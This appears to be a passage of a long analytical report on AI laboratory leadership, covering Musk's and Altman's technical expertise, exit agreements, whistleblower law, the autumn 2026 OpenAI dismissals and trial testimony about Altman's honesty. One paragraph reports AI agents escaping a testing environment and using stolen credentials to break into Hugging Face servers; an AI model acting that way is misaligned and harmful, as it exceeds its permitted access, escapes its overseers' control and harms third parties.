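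NBC identifies the system in the story as GPT-1, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-1 until June 2018, after Musk had left its board, so he probably saw an earlier version. That version may well have given stupid answers, even though the technology later led to ChatGPT. An expert might have recognised that a bad chatbot was a promising result, and Musk evidently didn't. The anecdote is stronger evidence that he treated researchers badly, which is a failure in running a technical organisation whether or not he understood the model.

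Brockman also had reasons to remember Musk unfavourably. He was a defendant, and his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, according to Local News Matters, a Californian news site. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters in reply that the real concern in 2017 was Brockman's own motives, given his evident desire for wealth. Brockman had written in his journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

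Other evidence from 2017 is milder. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a company in which Musk would hold a bare majority and they would each hold 11%. They would hardly have offered that to someone they considered hopeless, though Musk was also their main source of money. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, sent him a summary of the two men's views. They wanted to know how many hours a week he would give the company. They felt confident about software and machine learning but weak on hardware, where they hoped he would help. Brockman's doubt about Musk's time therefore predates the trial. The summary contains no complaint that Musk didn't understand AI, although Zilis was writing to Musk and may have left out anything too rude.

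When Musk testified a week earlier, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him what he knew about the company's "safety card". Musk smiled and answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Guide's *'I was a fool'* cites a Washington Post report that he was "not sure" what safety cards were, and presents the exchange as proof that he was out of touch.

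The question was a little unfair, because "safety card" is an informal name that someone familiar with the documents might not recognise at once. OpenAI calls its documents about a model's abilities, limits and safety tests system cards, and xAI calls its own version model cards. But someone who had read several could probably have guessed what Savitt meant. Musk had just told the court that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought profit, and he offered little detail about its safety procedures. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) said he appeared disingenuous, since his own company issues such cards. If he was pretending not to know, the exchange is evidence about his honesty rather than his knowledge.

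Musk's defenders have better evidence about recruiting and construction. *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman called Musk a "talent magnet" for OpenAI in its early days. Musk was already a competitor by 2023, so Altman had no reason to flatter him, and had also called him a jerk. Both Musk and Brockman may have helped recruit Sutskever. Musk claims a central part, while Brockman testified that he got Sutskever's final yes by text message just before OpenAI's launch.

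xAI says that in 2024 it put 100,000 Nvidia chips into a data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the speed superhuman. Huang had sold Musk the chips, but his other customers had not matched that speed. xAI has been less successful at making models. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that Musk renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" while SpaceX was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. The report is second-hand, and the name may have been a joke to spur people on. Even so, it fits Brockman and Sutskever's apparent view in 2017 that Musk could help most with hardware.

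### The claims about Altman

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that took 18 months and drew on more than 100 interviews. According to Wilkins, in *Sam Altman’s Coworkers Say He Can Barely Code*, engineers told the reporters that Altman lacked experience in programming and machine learning and sometimes confused basic terms.

In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow mentioned the "credible technologists" among his sources and said Altman was obviously not one of them, because "he's a business person". He talked far more about Altman's honesty. Altman spoke to him about a dozen times, and Farrow said he left out some material when Altman made a persuasive case against it.

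The claim grew more sweeping as other outlets repeated it. Wilkins's headline turned a lack of experience into an inability to code, and *Selling Blind*, in International Business Times UK, said that Altman had no clue how AI works. These articles all depend on the same investigation, so three of them are no stronger evidence than one would be. They also disagree about whether the sources were engineers, former employees or current and former colleagues. None names an engineer who made the claim or gives an example of a term that Altman got wrong. Wilkins quotes a named researcher, Carroll Wainwright, but on a separate complaint about Altman's habit of removing limits on himself.

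Altman replied in a blog post on 10 April, calling the investigation "incendiary". He admitted to being averse to conflict, which he said had caused great pain for himself and OpenAI. The post, as reported, did not mention his technical ability, but this proves little because he had more serious accusations to answer and someone had thrown a petrol bomb at his home that morning. Republic World's *Inside OpenAI* reports that the criticism was not universal and that many people at the company consider him a highly capable leader, although it doesn't name any of them either.

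The public record fits the modest claim that Sam Altman has limited technical expertise. He studied computer science for two years, left in 2005 to start a company, and has no research papers. In court he described himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). But a person can misuse a technical term and still understand what a system can do. The claim that he has no idea how AI works goes well beyond any published evidence, and he has spent more than a decade talking to people who build it.

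Many technology companies have done well under leaders who did not write the code. OpenAI has a chief scientist to choose research directions, and Altman focused mostly on raising money and releasing products early, which turned out to matter a great deal. The limits of his technical knowledge would matter more when he has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a leader who cannot follow the technical argument has to choose whose summary to believe.

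### Whether expert leaders do better

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher in London, argues that organisations full of specialists perform better under leaders who have excelled at the core work. She thinks such leaders are better at choosing people and projects, and that specialists are more willing to work for them.

Her best-known study, *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (Goodall, 2011), examined the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three fields: cancer, heart disease and digestive disorders. Quality scores were about 25% higher where the chief executive was a doctor. Because the study compared hospitals at a single point in time, it cannot separate the effect of doctors' leadership from the ability of excellent hospitals to attract distinguished doctors. The scores also depended partly on a hospital's reputation among doctors.

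In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) followed 55 British universities over time and found that research quality tended to improve after they appointed a leader whose research was heavily cited. Because the improvement came after the appointment, it cannot have led to the appointment. But a university that has already decided to spend more on research may choose an eminent scholar as part of the same plan, and would probably have improved anyway.

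Success is easier to measure in sport. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) used data from about 15,000 professional basketball games and found that former star players made the best coaches, an effect it described as large. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2015) examined 60 years of Formula One and found that the most successful team leaders had more often started as drivers or mechanics than as managers or engineers. The engineers had technical training too, so this result complicates any simple argument that technical degrees make better leaders. Practical experience of racing seems to have been more useful, or perhaps richer teams preferred to hire famous drivers.

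*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) followed chief executives who moved between English public hospitals and found little evidence that any of them changed how well a hospital performed. If chief executives hardly affect results, their expertise cannot matter much. But English hospitals work under tight government control, and the founder of an AI laboratory has far more freedom.

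*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied sales staff at 131 American firms and found that, among those promoted to manager, the best sellers tended to make worse managers. This may be because firms promoted top sellers almost automatically, while mediocre sellers had to show some other talent to get the job, rather than because selling well makes someone a bad manager. Something similar may be true of AI laboratories, where a person who becomes leader without a research record, as Altman did, probably has unusual strengths elsewhere.

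The closest research to the AI case is *Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2020), which found that about one in four American high-technology companies had a chief executive who had personally patented inventions. These companies produced more valuable patents than the others, especially in the areas where the chief executive had worked. To better isolate the chief executive's effect, Islam and Zein looked at changes of chief executive that the company's performance was unlikely to have caused. The results held, and they suggest that inventors are better at picking projects in their own field. Patents are a rough measure of innovation, and AI laboratories keep much of their best work secret instead of patenting it.

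Evidence on technical founders is weaker. In 2015 the investment firm First Round Capital analysed about 300 companies it had backed. Measured by growth in company value, those selling to businesses did 230% better if they had at least one technical co-founder, while those selling to consumers did 31% worse. A few huge successes can dominate such averages, and the firm studied only companies it had chosen to fund. Frontier laboratories sell to both groups, so even reliable figures of this kind would be of little help in judging whether technical founders improve their performance.

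There are too few frontier laboratories for a similar comparison. OpenAI under Altman and Anthropic under Amodei have both built leading models, and both men had expert researchers beside them. Together, the studies make it likely that a leader who has done technical work chooses technical projects somewhat better. They give much less reason to think that a laboratory cannot succeed if its chief scientist has that knowledge but its leader does not.

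### Expertise and honesty

Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that witnesses found fault mainly with Musk's technical knowledge and temper, and with Altman's honesty. Murati's sworn criticism of Altman, described in Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026), would be just as strong if he were an excellent programmer.

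Experts sometimes deceive. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published invented data in leading journals around 2000, and he had to know physics well to make the results believable.

A leader's technical expertise affects how to interpret a false statement. Suppose a chief executive announces that a model has passed a safety test when it has failed. If he has little technical knowledge, he may have misunderstood a briefing, and investigators would need to find out what the staff told him. There are fewer innocent explanations if he has designed such tests himself. A strong research record is therefore a reason to take a leader's technical claims more seriously and to be less forgiving when one turns out to be false.

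## What stops former staff from speaking and what protects them

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a leader's conduct from former staff, many of whom have promised not to talk or have a lot to lose if they do.

New employees at a laboratory sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal non-public information and often has no end date. It might stop a researcher from publishing the results of a failed safety test. When employees leave, the company may also ask them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. This can stop them from saying that they distrust the chief executive, even if all their reasons are already public.

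Former staff also have financial and career reasons to stay silent. They may need the company's permission to sell their shares, and their next employer may be run by friends of their former bosses. A lawsuit would take a far larger share of their money than of the company's. In March 2025 Meta persuaded a private arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. She had not worked in AI research, but her case could discourage staff at Meta's AI laboratory from speaking out.

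Some former staff speak anyway. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warned publicly that AI could become too powerful to control, and was due to testify to New York's city council within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exit papers from OpenAI (2024) show what a departing employee faced.

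1. After she resigned, a letter told her that her equity would stop vesting on her last day. To keep what had already vested, she had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days.
2. The release had a shorter deadline of its own, and became void if she did not sign within seven days.
3. By signing, she gave up nearly every claim against OpenAI, including claims for wrongful dismissal and for retaliation over whistleblowing. In return she kept her vested equity and received nothing else.
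4. She promised not to make disparaging statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date. She could discuss the terms only with her lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family.
5. If OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could take back the equity and make her pay its legal costs. A private arbitrator would decide most disputes.

Companies often offer departing employees something extra, such as a few months' pay, if they promise not to speak out, and an employee who would rather be free to speak can turn the money down. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which employees had already earned. A Californian employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat "egregious and unusual".

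The secrecy clause protected the other clauses by keeping them hidden. Current employees could not easily find out what they would have to sign, and a former employee who seemed content might have been bound to silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a proposal on a web forum, estimated that hundreds of people had been silenced this way.

The papers allowed former staff to give information to government agencies, but those who signed waived any money an agency might recover on their behalf. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected their right to do so.

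### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million as a result. On 17 May the news site Vox revealed that people could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement (passage reproduced in Willison, 2024).

Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology for the provision, in which he added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and allowed OpenAI to take back equity. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, had signed the letter with the 60-day demand. Hasnain, a blogger who excerpted the Vox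 report, quotes Kwon admitting to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

Chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature proves only that he could have known about the provision. His denial is harder to accept when it covers the whole practice, because a standard letter to departing staff stated the threat plainly. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew.

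Altman and other executives took questions at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reports that it also promised to stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard papers.

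When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly says the company released "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated mutual agreements, and they may know most about the leaders.

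OpenAI also still controlled who could sell shares. According to Vox, it had warned some departing employees who resisted the original terms that they might be shut out of future tender offers. In June 2024 the company told staff that former employees would be able to sell on the same terms as current ones.

Outsiders could not easily check who was free to speak, because a person still bound by the secrecy clause could not say so. The "canaries" proposal asked former employees to declare publicly that they were not bound by such a clause. Anyone who stayed silent might be bound, but might also have missed the request or not wanted the attention.

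### Anthropic and the other laboratories

According to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, Anthropic never made vested equity conditional on a non-disparagement agreement. He acknowledged in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them that June because they conflicted with its mission.

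McCandlish said some of the old agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A critic who had seen agreements replied that they plainly forbade it. The critic's version fits the experience of Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and accepted cash in return for signing. When he asked in 2024 to be released, Anthropic freed him from a non-disclosure clause as well as the promise not to criticise the company. McCandlish wrote in a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that everyone could now reveal having signed, but that Anthropic would still honour its mutual agreements.

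So Anthropic had also hidden agreements from the public, but its staff risked much less by refusing them. Nanda had no equity to lose, and he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak. The exit terms at Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese laboratories are much less documented. Their terms may be milder, or their former employees may be keeping quiet about them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

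On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements left them able to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies to agree to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity;
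- an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- freedom to raise concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but giving few details. The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, but they could hardly reveal confidential information in the same letter that asked for permission to reveal it.

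The last request is the most contentious, since the employee would decide when other channels had failed. Laboratories have good reasons not to leave that decision to each of several thousand employees. A leaked training method could save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars, and a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help someone defeat them. Internal reports may also name colleagues who did nothing wrong. And researchers may stop writing frankly about a model's faults if they expect newspapers to publish their messages.

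In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no commercial advantage. A company could protect its trade secrets strictly and still let staff disclose that it had skipped a test. The line is harder to draw in practice, because a useful warning about a model often has to explain how the model works. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify a ban on criticism, since a confidentiality agreement already protects secrets.

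### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law, as the "Right to Warn" letter pointed out. Newer rules narrow this gap, but each limits who is protected, what they can report and whom they can tell.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government; managers and internal investigators |
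| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who work on the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and applicants | Breaches of certain EU laws | The employer, authorities and sometimes the public |
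| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers | Breaches of law, or danger to health and safety | The employer, regulators and sometimes the public |

SB 53 is the American law written most directly for these laboratories. It protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. The company may not punish them for the report or use a contract to prevent it, even if the activities break no other law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors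 every quarter.

Suppose a laboratory cuts its safety testing from six weeks to one before a release, and a researcher thinks this is reckless but cannot point to a specific danger. If the company's published safety framework specifies six weeks, she can report a breach of SB 53, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the framework calls only for "appropriate testing", she probably has no protection. The vaguer a company's commitments are, the less its staff can safely report. It is less clear how much SB 53 helps someone who has already left, because the law refers to employees.

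A stock market listing gives staff another way to report concerns. If Anthropic told investors that it followed a safety procedure and an employee had good reason to think that was false, she could report it as possible fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Staff at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta can do the same, but OpenAI is not yet listed.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the conduct they report is legal. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

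European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU directive can protect someone who speaks to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employment contract cannot remove that right. The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The British law, which matters most for Google DeepMind's staff in London, covers dangers even when no law has been broken and overrides any contract that would prevent a protected report.

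### What the laboratories promise

The companies' own policies could fill some of the remaining gaps. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven American and Chinese laboratories and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and confirms that staff may go to the authorities.

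Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and non-disparagement clauses could not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clauses existed. This comes close to the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter. xAI's 2025 risk framework has one sentence on the subject, which assures employees that they can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Alphabet and Meta rely mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which ban retaliation but were written to cover every kind of misconduct.

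These documents barely cover the situation in the letter's last request, in which an employee has tried every internal channel and wants to publish. They also let the company decide whether someone made a protected report or mishandled information.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI faced that question when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In July 2026 it had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

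OpenAI at first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI referred to a "thorough investigation" in a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). AP reports that OpenAI insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

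The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that board members and senior executives knew Balesni was doing this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

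Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article about it on 1 September.

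Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and what their jobs were, but little about what they did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have published the messages or the findings of the investigation. OpenAI may owe the researchers some privacy, but by staying silent it also avoids having to defend its decision in detail.

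Both sides could be partly right, because someone could have broken a written rule while doing what managers had tolerated or encouraged. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang's account also makes it harder to explain all three dismissals as punishment for working with outside safety experts, since the incident she describes had nothing to do with those experts. The best evidence would be the written policy, with its date, and the messages that supposedly broke it. METR could also confirm what it received from Korbak, if OpenAI allowed it to.

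The law probably would not have protected the researchers even if they had shared information because of a serious danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on social media that California law protects employees who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who take them to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly.

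His view is reasonable when an employee picks an outside group herself, but less so when the company has invited the group in and made her its contact. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep that promise and to write down how staff may work with such organisations. Until OpenAI does, its remaining safety researchers have to guess how much they can tell an evaluator without risking their jobs.

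## What former staff have said about their leaders

A court can make people answer questions they would rather avoid, even if they have signed agreements not to talk. The largest sworn record about any laboratory's leader comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026. Several of Altman's former colleagues testified against him. For the other laboratories, outsiders rely mostly on resignation posts, interviews and leaks.

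### What Musk claimed and what the jury decided

Musk argued that his donations to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, so the recipients could use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust and enriching themselves when they turned OpenAI into a commercial business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion for charity, an end to the for-profit structure, and the court to remove both men from their posts.

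The case depended on what the founders had told one another, so the lawyers spent much of the trial arguing over whom to believe. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors in his closing argument that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants could not win. A lawyer for OpenAI answered that no document and no other witness supported Musk's account.

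On 18 May all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They answered only the questions about timing, as shown in the part of the court document reproduced by The Decoder (2026). The jury was advisory, as AP notes, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers formally made the decision. She said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman had been honest, so OpenAI cannot treat the verdict as a finding that he was. Musk wrote afterwards that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict doesn't support that claim either, because the jurors never reached the question of whether the two men had stolen one.

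The time limit for suing normally starts when someone learns, or should have learned, of the facts. Musk sued in 2024, so the jurors presumably thought he had enough information to sue by about 2021. That slightly weakens his claim that the two men changed course behind his back, although he could have known enough to sue and still have been lied to about the rest.

Musk said he would appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026) reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims. The judge had suggested that he would struggle on appeal, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact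 and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Such appeals often take more than a year. The arguments Musk filed with a federal appeals court in November 2026 concern a different verdict, about his purchase of Twitter, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

### What witnesses swore about Altman

Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had worked with Altman since the company began. He testified in person on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. He said this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

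He had put his evidence in a memo for the board in 2023. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) in October 2025, he said that the memo was 52 pages long and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He had sent it only to the outside directors, in a self-deleting form, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussion if he heard about it.

According to Hagey, one of the screenshots concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed a review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying that. This is much better evidence than a general complaint about Altman's character, because it is a specific written statement that a named colleague could confirm or deny. It does not show whether Altman lied or had misunderstood a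 conversation.

Sutskever did not retract the memo when he changed sides in 2023. He testified that he signed the letter for Altman's reinstatement to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). He also confirmed that the remaining directors discussed a merger after Altman's dismissal in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and said he was "not excited" about it.

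Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in a recording that the court played on 6 May. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had at times deceived her and others, had undermined her in her job and had pitted executives against each other. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always."

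The trial also made public a memo that Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes her complaint that constant panic about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". She thought OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything, fast. Only Altman had access to the memo, so she was hardly writing it to turn others against him. She criticizes his management here but doesn't accuse him of lying.

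Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone who only wanted to damage him would probably have left that out, though it also shows that she did not think his dishonesty was reason enough to remove him then.

Toner, one of the outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified on video that the process started when Sutskever confided in her. She said that no single event decided the matter and that the directors had seen a pattern concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley, another outside director, also questioned Altman's truthfulness.

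Both had said as much in an article for The Economist in May 2024, where they wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had told the board privately that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers, from the new board, rejected these claims in the same magazine and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Each side was describing its own dealings with him at a different time, and Altman had good reason to be careful with a board that had just reinstated him.

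Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. She said she had raised concerns about Altman in "a couple of instances". Her account fits Toner's earlier one about how the directors learned of ChatGPT, but Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

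Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI. The sworn record therefore contains far more about how Altman treated executives and directors than about whether he misled the public on safety.

### Altman's answers and his defenders

Altman took the stand on 12 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news site, Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman paused and said, "I think so." When Molo asked whether he always told the truth and whether he had misled people he worked with, Altman avoided a direct answer and eventually said he believed he was an honest businessperson.

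Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He did not give the jury another explanation of particular incidents in these answers.

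During the negotiations of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Altman a message asking, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. When asked about the message in court, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, which helps to explain why his two colleagues were uncertain what he wanted from OpenAI.

Altman testified that his conditions for returning in 2023 were the departure of the old directors and a stable board that "would work with me". When asked whether he, as head of the nonprofit, could dismiss himself as head of the company, he resisted the question for a while, then said he had no present intention of doing so.

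Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in all his direct experience Altman had "been honest with me". His evidence and Murati's could both be true, since she complained that Altman told different people different things, and Achiam may have heard the accurate version. OpenAI's lawyers reminded the jury that most of the staff had signed the letter supporting Altman, and their lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination".

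### Altman's outside investments

Documents shown at the trial revealed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names three of them: the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board Altman chaired until recently. He invested $375 million in Helion in 2021. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras.

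Altman said that he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and generally taken no part in the decisions they affected. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. But Taylor joined the board in late 2023, so he could not speak from experience about what Altman had told the previous directors.

Recusal also leaves part of the conflict of interest unresolved. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a chip maker worth $8 billion, a stake of $80 million. His laboratory announces a large order, investors become more confident in the chip maker, and its valuation triples. He gains $160 million even if he stayed out of the negotiations and the laboratory paid a fair price. The employees who negotiated the order also knew that their boss owned part of the chip maker.

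Until early 2024, Altman legally owned OpenAI's fund for investing in start-ups. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest, but Toner complained in her 2024 interview that he had not told the board about it. If she is right, her criticism is fair even though he made no money from the fund.

At the trial Molo also challenged what Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023. Asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman had said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. He did not mention an indirect interest through another company. According to OpenAI's website, a Y Combinator fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before Altman worked there full-time. His statement was accurate about shares he held directly, and the indirect interest was probably trivial to a man of his wealth, but he gave the senators an incomplete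 answer.

### Musk's conduct

OpenAI argued that Musk wanted control and had sued to hurt a competitor. Time (2026) quotes the company's lead lawyer, William Savitt, telling jurors that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity, but his company xAI would still have gained if the court had broken up its rival.

The best evidence about Musk's push for control came from Sutskever, who by then was not an ally of Altman. He testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but that Musk's demand for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman recalled the co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk answering that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, and had stopped his quarterly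 donations of $5 million when he did not get his way.

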